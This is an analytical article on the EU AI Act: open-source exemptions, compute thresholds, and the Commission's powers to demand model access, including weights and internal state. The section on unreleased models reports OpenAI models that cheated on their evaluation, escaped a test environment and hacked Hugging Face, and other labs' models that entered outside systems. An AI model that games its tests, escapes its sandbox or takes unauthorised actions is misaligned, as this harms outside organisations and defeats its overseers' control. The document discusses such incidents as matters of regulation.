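# The EU AI Act on open-source exemptions and regulator access to model internals

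## What the Act exempts when a model is released as open source

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages, the last in August 2028. Most of them concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as a chatbot or software for border control. The Act bans a few uses, sets requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. A separate chapter, which the European Commission (the EU's executive) enforces, covers the models inside these products. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface.

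A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation its training took.

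The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. If a Californian company uploads its model to someone else's public repository, the company is therefore the provider, not the repository's owner. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

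The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What falls away and what stays

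Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, according to the consolidated July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must keep a technical file on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must write documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' notices that reserve their works. It must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market.

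If a model qualifies as open source, Article 53(2) exempts its provider from preparing the technical file and the documentation for downstream companies, and Article 54(6) exempts the provider from appointing a representative. Neither exemption applies to models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
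|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (providers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act's preamble explains the split. Recital 102 says that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and that publishing their weights, architecture and usage information ensures "high levels of transparency". On that view, documentation prepared for the authorities would largely repeat public information. But an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the European Commission still requires exempt providers to have a copyright policy and provide a training summary.

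Exempt providers do not have to appoint a representative in the EU. Under Article 54, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the representative verifies that the technical file exists, keeps a copy for ten years and can answer the AI Office in the provider's place. Without a representative, the AI Office may have nobody inside the EU to write to if the provider is based in the United States or China. The provider must still cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), because the exemption lifts only that article's two documentation duties. The Commission also keeps its powers to inspect the model.

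### The separate rule for open-source systems

Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, which readers easily confuse with the one for models. The Act exempts an open-source system unless someone places it on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or it falls under Article 5 (banned practices) or Article 50 (transparency). The law firm Orrick called this exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). Article 50 covers systems that interact with people and systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video, so it will apply to most products built on general-purpose models, whatever their licence.

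Suppose a developer publishes a language model under an open licence and a second company turns it into a tool for border control. The developer may claim the exemption in Article 53(2). The company is not exempt under Article 2(12), because its product is high-risk. It must therefore meet the requirements for high-risk systems without the documentation that a closed model's provider would have had to give it.

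Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists another open-source provision, Article 25(4). This article exempts people who publish tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from duties towards the companies that use them. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages these developers to write model cards and data sheets anyway.

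In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the wording of Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) did not change. But the amendment narrowed the exemption in Article 2(12) by adding two practices to the banned list in Article 5. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

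An open-source image generator can fall under the bans even if its developer never intended it to produce prohibited output. The bans apply if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the developer has not built in reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits what the developer must do when users get round the safeguards. The developer owes only corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributes the system. The recital gives the example of open-source releases, where the developer cannot patch copies on other people's computers.

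### Licence, money and published information

Article 53(2) has no application procedure, so providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and the AI Office may later disagree. Paragraphs 72 to 92 of the 2025 guidelines explain how the European Commission interprets the conditions. The Commission bases its enforcement on that reading, but that reading does not bind providers because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

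The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer may verify the identity of people who download the weights, as a security measure, but may not refuse them because of their country of origin. It may ask for credit, and may require people who pass the model on to do so under the same or comparable terms. It may not limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or demand a separate licence for particular commercial uses. A clause that obliges a company to negotiate once its monthly users exceed some number disqualifies the licence for everyone, including companies below that number. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download for free, may therefore not qualify for the Act's exemptions.

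It is less clear how far a licence may restrict use of the model, because two paragraphs of the guidelines differ. Under paragraph 80, the licence should permit use "without any restrictions" beyond those that secure attribution and distribution on comparable terms. Under paragraph 84, a licensor may bar uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Paragraph 84 therefore allows an otherwise permissive licence to forbid work on biological weapons, even though paragraph 80 on its own would disqualify that licence.

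Paragraph 84 is best read as an exception to paragraph 80, since otherwise it would have no effect. That reading allows a clause against designing weapons, but it doesn't settle the status of the long acceptable-use policies that some developers attach to their models. These may ban weapons design alongside spam or unlicensed medical advice. Some of the bans plausibly address a significant risk, while others seem to protect the developer's reputation. The guidelines leave open whether one disproportionate restriction disqualifies the whole licence. If it does, each restriction a developer adds could lose it the exemption. A standard software licence with no use restrictions avoids this problem, but gives the developer no contractual control over misuse.

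Under Recital 103, a model also loses the exemption if its provider charges for access, use, modification or distribution, and the European Commission extends this to indirect charges. A model therefore doesn't qualify if it is dual-licensed so that academics get it free and businesses pay, if it works only with paid technical support, or if its provider hosts it exclusively on its own paid platform. Hosting it exclusively on a free platform that shows paid advertisements also disqualifies it. The Commission takes the same view of collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the data is used only for the security of the model. A developer that checks identities before download therefore can't use those records for marketing without losing the exemption.

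A provider may sell optional support, training, plug-ins or a premium version with advanced features, as long as the open model stays usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation. The word "exclusively" in the hosting example matters for open-weight developers, who usually publish the weights and also sell access to the same model on their own servers. On the Commission's reasoning, that arrangement does not rule out the exemption, because customers can download the model and run it elsewhere.

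Lastly, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, in a form clear enough for others to use and modify the model. Usage information includes at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. Downstream companies would have received much of this under the documentation duty, so they lose less from the exemption than it appears. The authorities lose more, because the technical file would have described how the developer trained and tested the model and how much computing power and energy this took. The European Commission lists all of these among the file's contents, and an exempt provider need not publish any of them. The provider also need not release training data or training code, so a model can be open source under the Act even if nobody outside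 the company could reproduce it.

### How systemic risk ends the exemption

Providers of open-source models that pose systemic risk must still meet the documentation duties and appoint a representative. Under *Recital 104*, an open licence and full transparency are not a "sufficient reason" to exempt such a model. Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

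A model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes such capabilities when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it by delegated act. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026, and whether it is set at the right level is disputed.

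A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing power before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. The duty to notify can therefore arise months before anyone downloads a very large open model, and the exemption never applies to that model.

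The provider may contest the classification in the same notification, under the European Commission's *Article 52*. It bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks despite meeting the threshold, and its arguments must manifestly call into question the presumption that it does. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, citing actual or forecast benchmark scores and details such as the architecture and the amount of training data. The European Commission will count safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, as mitigation of a systemic risk and will not accept them as evidence that the risk is absent.

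The Commission must hear the provider and give it access to the file before rejecting its arguments, and all the duties continue to apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, and an open model that meets the other conditions would then regain the exemption. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

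### Three worked examples

Much turns on a single number, so it matters how providers calculate it. They may work from hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Or they may work from the model's design. For large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a token is a word or a piece of one), the European Commission offers an approximation:

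C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in floating-point operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four on the backward pass, when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights.

A hypothetical dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is below the 10^25 threshold, so the provider can claim the exemption if it releases the model under an open licence. The provider could train the same model on nearly 24 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

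Training a dense model with 405 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, regardless of its licence.

The third model is a sparse model, known as a mixture of experts, with a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active for any one token. The guidelines state the formula only for dense models, with P as the total number of parameters. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. The usual adaptation is to count only active parameters, which gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 2.9 × 10^24. This fits the more general rule in the same annex, that compute equals the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each pass, because idle parameters perform no operations. On that count the model uses less than half the compute of the 70-billion-parameter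 one and keeps the exemption, unless its capabilities reach the level of the most advanced models or the Commission designates it.

These sums cover only the main training run, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. A provider must also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples it discarded. It need not count evaluations, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one (distillation). Estimates may be off by up to 30%. The European Commission treats everything the same provider does after the main run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer that keeps improving an exempt model can push it over the threshold and lose the exemption.

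### When someone else modifies the model

Open weights make a model easier to modify, but most people who fine-tune one do not become its provider by doing so. The European Commission treats them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, the point at which it expects a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the whole model on another five trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications come close to this.

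The rule is much stricter when the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The limit then falls to a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, a third of 10^23 corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth of the earlier figure. The exemption makes this situation more likely because an exempt provider has to publish the model's architecture but not its training compute. A modifier who can count the parameters may still have no idea how many tokens the model was trained on.

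A modifier that crosses the limit takes on a provider's duties only for the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. The guidelines do not prevent it from claiming the open-source exemption if it releases the modified model on qualifying terms and the model poses no systemic risk.

If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. A modifier can also turn an exempt model into a systemic-risk one, because cumulative compute includes the compute used to train any weights the modifier started from. Someone who used 4 × 10^24 operations to modify the 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the one-third limit and bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

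## What the Commission may demand to see inside a model

The open-source exemption removes paperwork but does not reduce the European Commission's powers of investigation, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can send written questions, order access to a model, require changes to it, have it withdrawn from the market and impose fines. It can skip some of these steps, but if it only wants to check compliance, it must ask questions before it can examine a model's internals.

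### Written questions and structured dialogue

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

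The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, requests access to the model or requires any measures. A dialogue before an access request covers the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing that risk. The dialogue is optional at every stage, so a provider can't refuse to answer questions because the AI Office didn't hold one first.

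### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two reasons. It may check whether the provider of any such model complies with the Act, but it must first request information in writing under Article 91 and find the response insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. This second kind of evaluation requires no earlier questions, but it can concern only a model that poses systemic risk under the Act. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

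For either kind of evaluation, the Commission may request access through an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusal.

### How deep ordered access may go

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the European Commission may ask for under Article 92, which does not itself mention weights or servers. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August. When the Commission orders access, its decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each answer)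 and throughput. These requirements matter because an evaluator who needs many thousands of answers can't get them through a slow or rationed connection.

Article 2(2) of the regulation says that access may include:

- APIs, through which evaluators can send prompts and read the answers much as a paying customer would
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- the source code
- the weights
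- the infrastructure used to host the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model.

The last item, "system state", extends access the furthest. The regulation does not define the term, but it can naturally be read to include activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a prompt. An evaluator who can read and change activations can test what produces an answer, while an API user can only guess from the output. The term could also cover things such as hidden instructions that the provider adds to each conversation.

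Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", but the regulation says it "is not limited to" those levels. It must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The AI Office would struggle to justify taking control of a company's servers to check a copyright policy, but it would have a much better case if it wanted to know whether a model could disable its own monitoring. Within the access the Commission orders, the provider may not leave in place technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

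The list does not mention training data. The Commission could argue that employees have access to it, or that it is one of the model "elements" that the provider must make accessible under Article 2(4). A provider could reply that a dataset is not part of the finished model. The Commission can avoid that argument by asking about the data under Article 91, although a written description is a poor substitute for the data itself.

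The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a provider could read the test questions in its logs and train its next model to pass them. However, switching off logging also leaves the provider without its own record of which evaluators did what to the model.

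National authorities have a narrower power over high-risk AI systems. Under Article 74(13), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, they may see a system's source code only if they need it to assess conformity with the requirements for those systems and tests based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements to 2027 and 2028, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

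### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally chooses them through an open call and may keep a standing list of candidates, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

In judging independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert under the regulation. A strict bar would exclude organisations that test models under contract for developers, which may have the most experience, but a lenient reading would let a developer's recent contractor inspect that developer's model or a competitor's.

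Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. The Commission must assess those protocols before it appoints anyone, which makes sense because an expert may handle unpublished weights. A provider may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment in response to an objection if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. It may also do so if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

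### Required measures, interim bans and fines

The Commission can use *Article 93* with or without a prior evaluation. It may require a provider to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A recall must be necessary and appropriate, like any measure under the article, but the article sets no further condition for it. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

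The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines but don't mention interim bans.

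Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access to its model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that ignore a request for information, give misleading answers or fail to take a required measure. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which may be more than a small developer earns in a year. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

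The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and may see the documents cited in them, with other parties' business secrets removed. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time the case spends in court.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account commitments made under a code of practice. The relevant code is the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can use to show that they meet their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), their commitments include reassessing risks after serious incidents, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher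 at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could start by checking whether the companies keep these promises.

### How the powers apply to an exempt open model

An exempt provider may have no technical file, so a request for one may produce nothing. But Article 91 also lets the Commission request "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. The Commission could therefore ask how much computation went into training, to check the model against the compute threshold. It could also ask how the provider makes money, or how it filtered out works whose owners had reserved their rights. Questions about energy use would be harder to justify, because that information belongs in the technical file and has little to do with an exempt provider's remaining duties.

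An exempt provider's answers may also be worse, because it may have to reconstruct the details of its training and testing from old notes and the memories of former staff. A provider that has to keep a file records these details in a set form as it goes.

The AI Office can evaluate an exempt model only to check compliance, because systemic-risk evaluations cover only models without an exemption. It can download the weights like anyone else, without an order. An order would be useful for what the developer hasn't released, such as training code, or the servers and filters behind its own hosted version.

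An exempt provider that has no EU representative must answer the Commission directly. If it has no legal personality, the people authorised by law or by its statutes to represent it must respond. If a loose group of volunteers has no statutes, it is unclear who would have to answer. The Commission could fine an uncooperative provider outside the EU, but would have difficulty collecting the money if the provider had no assets or customers in Europe.

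### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he is well placed to know the date but is not a neutral judge of the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

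The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv reported that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one before it imposes a fine.

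Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen did not name them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Meta and Mistral have released open-weight models, but the published accounts do not establish that they or any other open-weight developer received a request. It would be surprising if none had, because exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, and the Commission questioned more companies about those subjects than about any others.

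In August, Virkkunen explained that some providers had received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. The position of OpenAI and Anthropic became clearer in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient. That finding alone would not permit a compliance evaluation. Article 92 requires that information gathered under Article 91 be insufficient, so the answers to the formal requests would also have to be insufficient.

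The only enforcement steps the Commission has made public are requests for information, not orders for access. Cornelißen reported that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA is separate from the Commission, and Anthropic had offered it access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission had any power to compel access.

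The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that would carry out evaluations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has enough legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. The office can bring in some of that expertise under the rules on outside experts.

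### Models that nobody has released

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reported that the models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. Anthropic and Google later disclosed that some of their models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests. These incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers a model before its provider places it on the market.

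The Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service by its developer. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who described the Act as product legislation, was less certain and said experts had reached no consensus.

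The Commission has taken two positions that do not quite match. It told Soares that providers' duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Stan (2026) goes further than the official in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writing without qualification that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

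Scannell's reading is too broad for a model that its developer intends to release. The duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can arise before training starts, so at least one duty applies during development. The official's theory is weak for a different reason. The Act refers to placing a model on the market or putting a system into service, and hacking a company that does business in Europe is neither in the ordinary sense. The Commission's case is weakest for an experimental model that the developer never meant to sell.

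The Commission has nevertheless begun to act on the broader view. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository. It can also question OpenAI and Anthropic about their general security practices without settling the dispute, because both companies have other models on the EU market. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. A formal alert from the panel could lead to a systemic-risk evaluation, and a company that refused access could then take the question to the Court of Justice.

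Publishing an open-weight model's weights in the EU places the model on the market, which ends the dispute over the Commission's authority. But a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so an inspection or an interim ban would be most useful before release, when that authority is least certain.

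## Arguments for and against lighter duties for open models

Some people want open models to face the same duties as closed ones, or stricter ones, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Others want lighter duties because many open developers are small or unpaid. The Act's exemption is a compromise that negotiators reached in late 2023.

### The 2023 negotiations

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, covered only high-risk AI systems, so it applied to a model only once someone built the model into such a system. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the draft to general-purpose AI, including open-source releases. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Article 28b of its version, which The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reproduces, covered every "foundation model" (the negotiators'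 term for roughly what a general-purpose model is), whether or not it had an open-source licence. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for all foundation models, open or closed, with no sanctions at first, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies these models, reported that the French developer Mistral had complained loudly about the burden of compliance. But the European DIGITAL SME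 Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology businesses, wanted binding duties on model developers. Most small businesses use models that others have built, so they benefit from the developers' documentation.

The Commission then proposed a weaker text that kept stricter duties for the most powerful models, and the negotiators reached a deal in early December. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) described the result as a mix of the Council's and the Parliament's versions. Ordinary models were exempt from the requirements for a quality management system and outside experts, and open-source models were also exempt from the documentation requirements.

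### The case for relief at every size

GitHub, which hosts software projects, argued in a 2023 op-ed for Fortune that compliance is "appropriately the responsibility of entities that incorporate open source components" in their applications. Drafts of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and Product Liability Directive offered a precedent. They exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction and made manufacturers that built it into a product responsible for that product's compliance.

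In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future cited that precedent in a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They explained why volunteers could not meet some of the Parliament's demands. A quality management system needs staff who know both the law and the technology. Open projects often train on borrowed computers and can't measure the energy they use. EleutherAI was an informal group of researchers for nearly three years, so it was unclear who could have kept its documents for the required ten years.

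Yet the six organisations asked for only a partial exemption. They wanted the Act to state that sharing components in a public repository does not count as placing them on the market. For models that do reach the market, they accepted requirements for risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation, whatever the licence. Article 53(2) now waives similar documentation for open models, so a company that releases one commercially gets more relief from paperwork than these organisations requested. A research group that uploads a model for free may get less than they requested, because the Act can treat a free upload as placing the model on the market.

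Supporters also argue that open models reduce dependence on a few suppliers, and some evidence supports this. Fortune (2026) reported that the American start-up Cursor had used a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to another. After Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven companies soon offered it through a single marketplace, according to Willison (2026). Customers could change hosts without changing models, although most of the seven charged the same price for input.

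Open weights may also shift customers' dependence to other products and services. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that the leading companies' advantage increasingly lies in what surrounds the weights, such as deployment infrastructure and safety tools. Kimi K3 is also far too large to run on an ordinary company's own machines. Still, unlike a customer of a closed model, a customer with a copy of the weights can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or shuts down.

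The main objection is that an open licence is a poor guide to which developers need lighter duties. In July 2026 NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among 25 companies that signed a letter urging the US Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. None of those four would struggle to write a technical file. In the 2023 debate, the Mozilla Foundation suggested letting small companies and non-profits apply for waivers from particular duties. Stanford CRFM favoured exempting students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. A defender of the licence test can reply that applications take time, whereas a developer using an open licence can publish without waiting for approval. That is a reason to make a size-based exemption automatic, but not to extend it to a company as large as Meta.

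### The case for the Act's compromise

Many participants in the 2023 debate supported tiers, with few duties for ordinary models and many for the most powerful. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed them in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), using training compute as a proxy for risk until better measures existed. Stanford CRFM proposed a lower tier of low-cost public disclosures and an upper tier that added adversarial testing and external audits. It presented this as common ground between the negotiators, not as ideal regulation.

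One can support tiers without supporting the open-source exemption. The disclosures Stanford CRFM proposed would have applied to any commercial or well-resourced developer, including one that published its weights. The Act's compromise rests on the further claim that openness justifies waiving documentation for models in the lower tier, but that models in the upper tier are too dangerous for any waiver. Developers who reach the upper tier can also afford its duties, since the European Commission estimates that training a model at the compute threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

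Critics object to relying so heavily on one number, training compute. Stanford CRFM wanted the upper tier to depend on demonstrated impact, such as how many people or applications use a model. It acknowledged that this is harder to track for open models, and suggested that application developers declare which models they use. But a model gains users only after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights. The Future Society's defence of compute is stronger on this point, because developers know the figure and can predict it before training.

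### The case for duties that follow capability

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed in *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that the Act define general-purpose AI "irrespective of how it is placed on the market". When the three governments proposed self-regulation, the institute called this "a dangerous misstep" in *Protect the EU AI Act* and argued that "controls begin upstream, not downstream". That argument is more pressing for open models because a company that builds a product on one can add filters, but an attacker who downloads the weights can leave the filters out and train away the model's refusals.

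An essay in Tech Policy Press argued against open-source exemptions, but its author also favoured thresholds and did not want a permanent ban on open release. Under this proposal, developers could publish a model if they showed that nobody could repurpose it for harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers in which the decision to release depends on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk".

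No developer can prove that a general-purpose model has no harmful use. If regulators strictly required such proof, nobody could publish an advanced model, and the few companies selling closed ones would gain. Defenders would also lose, because a team checking old software for flaws needs some of the same skills as an attacker. Supporters of the requirement can answer that most models would fall below any sensible threshold, and that a developer near the frontier could show that its model adds little to what attackers already have. Moonshot tried to make that argument in October 2026.

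Above the compute threshold, a model's duties under the Act already don't depend on whether its licence is open. The remaining dispute is about capable models below the threshold, and whether developers should have to persuade a regulator before publishing a model.

### How much work the exemption saves

In December 2023, The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's Article 28b. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it put compliance at 1.34% of a total investment of €61 million. For one trained with 10^26, the share fell to 0.07%. These figures included extra internal and external testing, which the final Act does not require for ordinary models, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. About €330,000 of that was for the quality management system that the final Act dropped.

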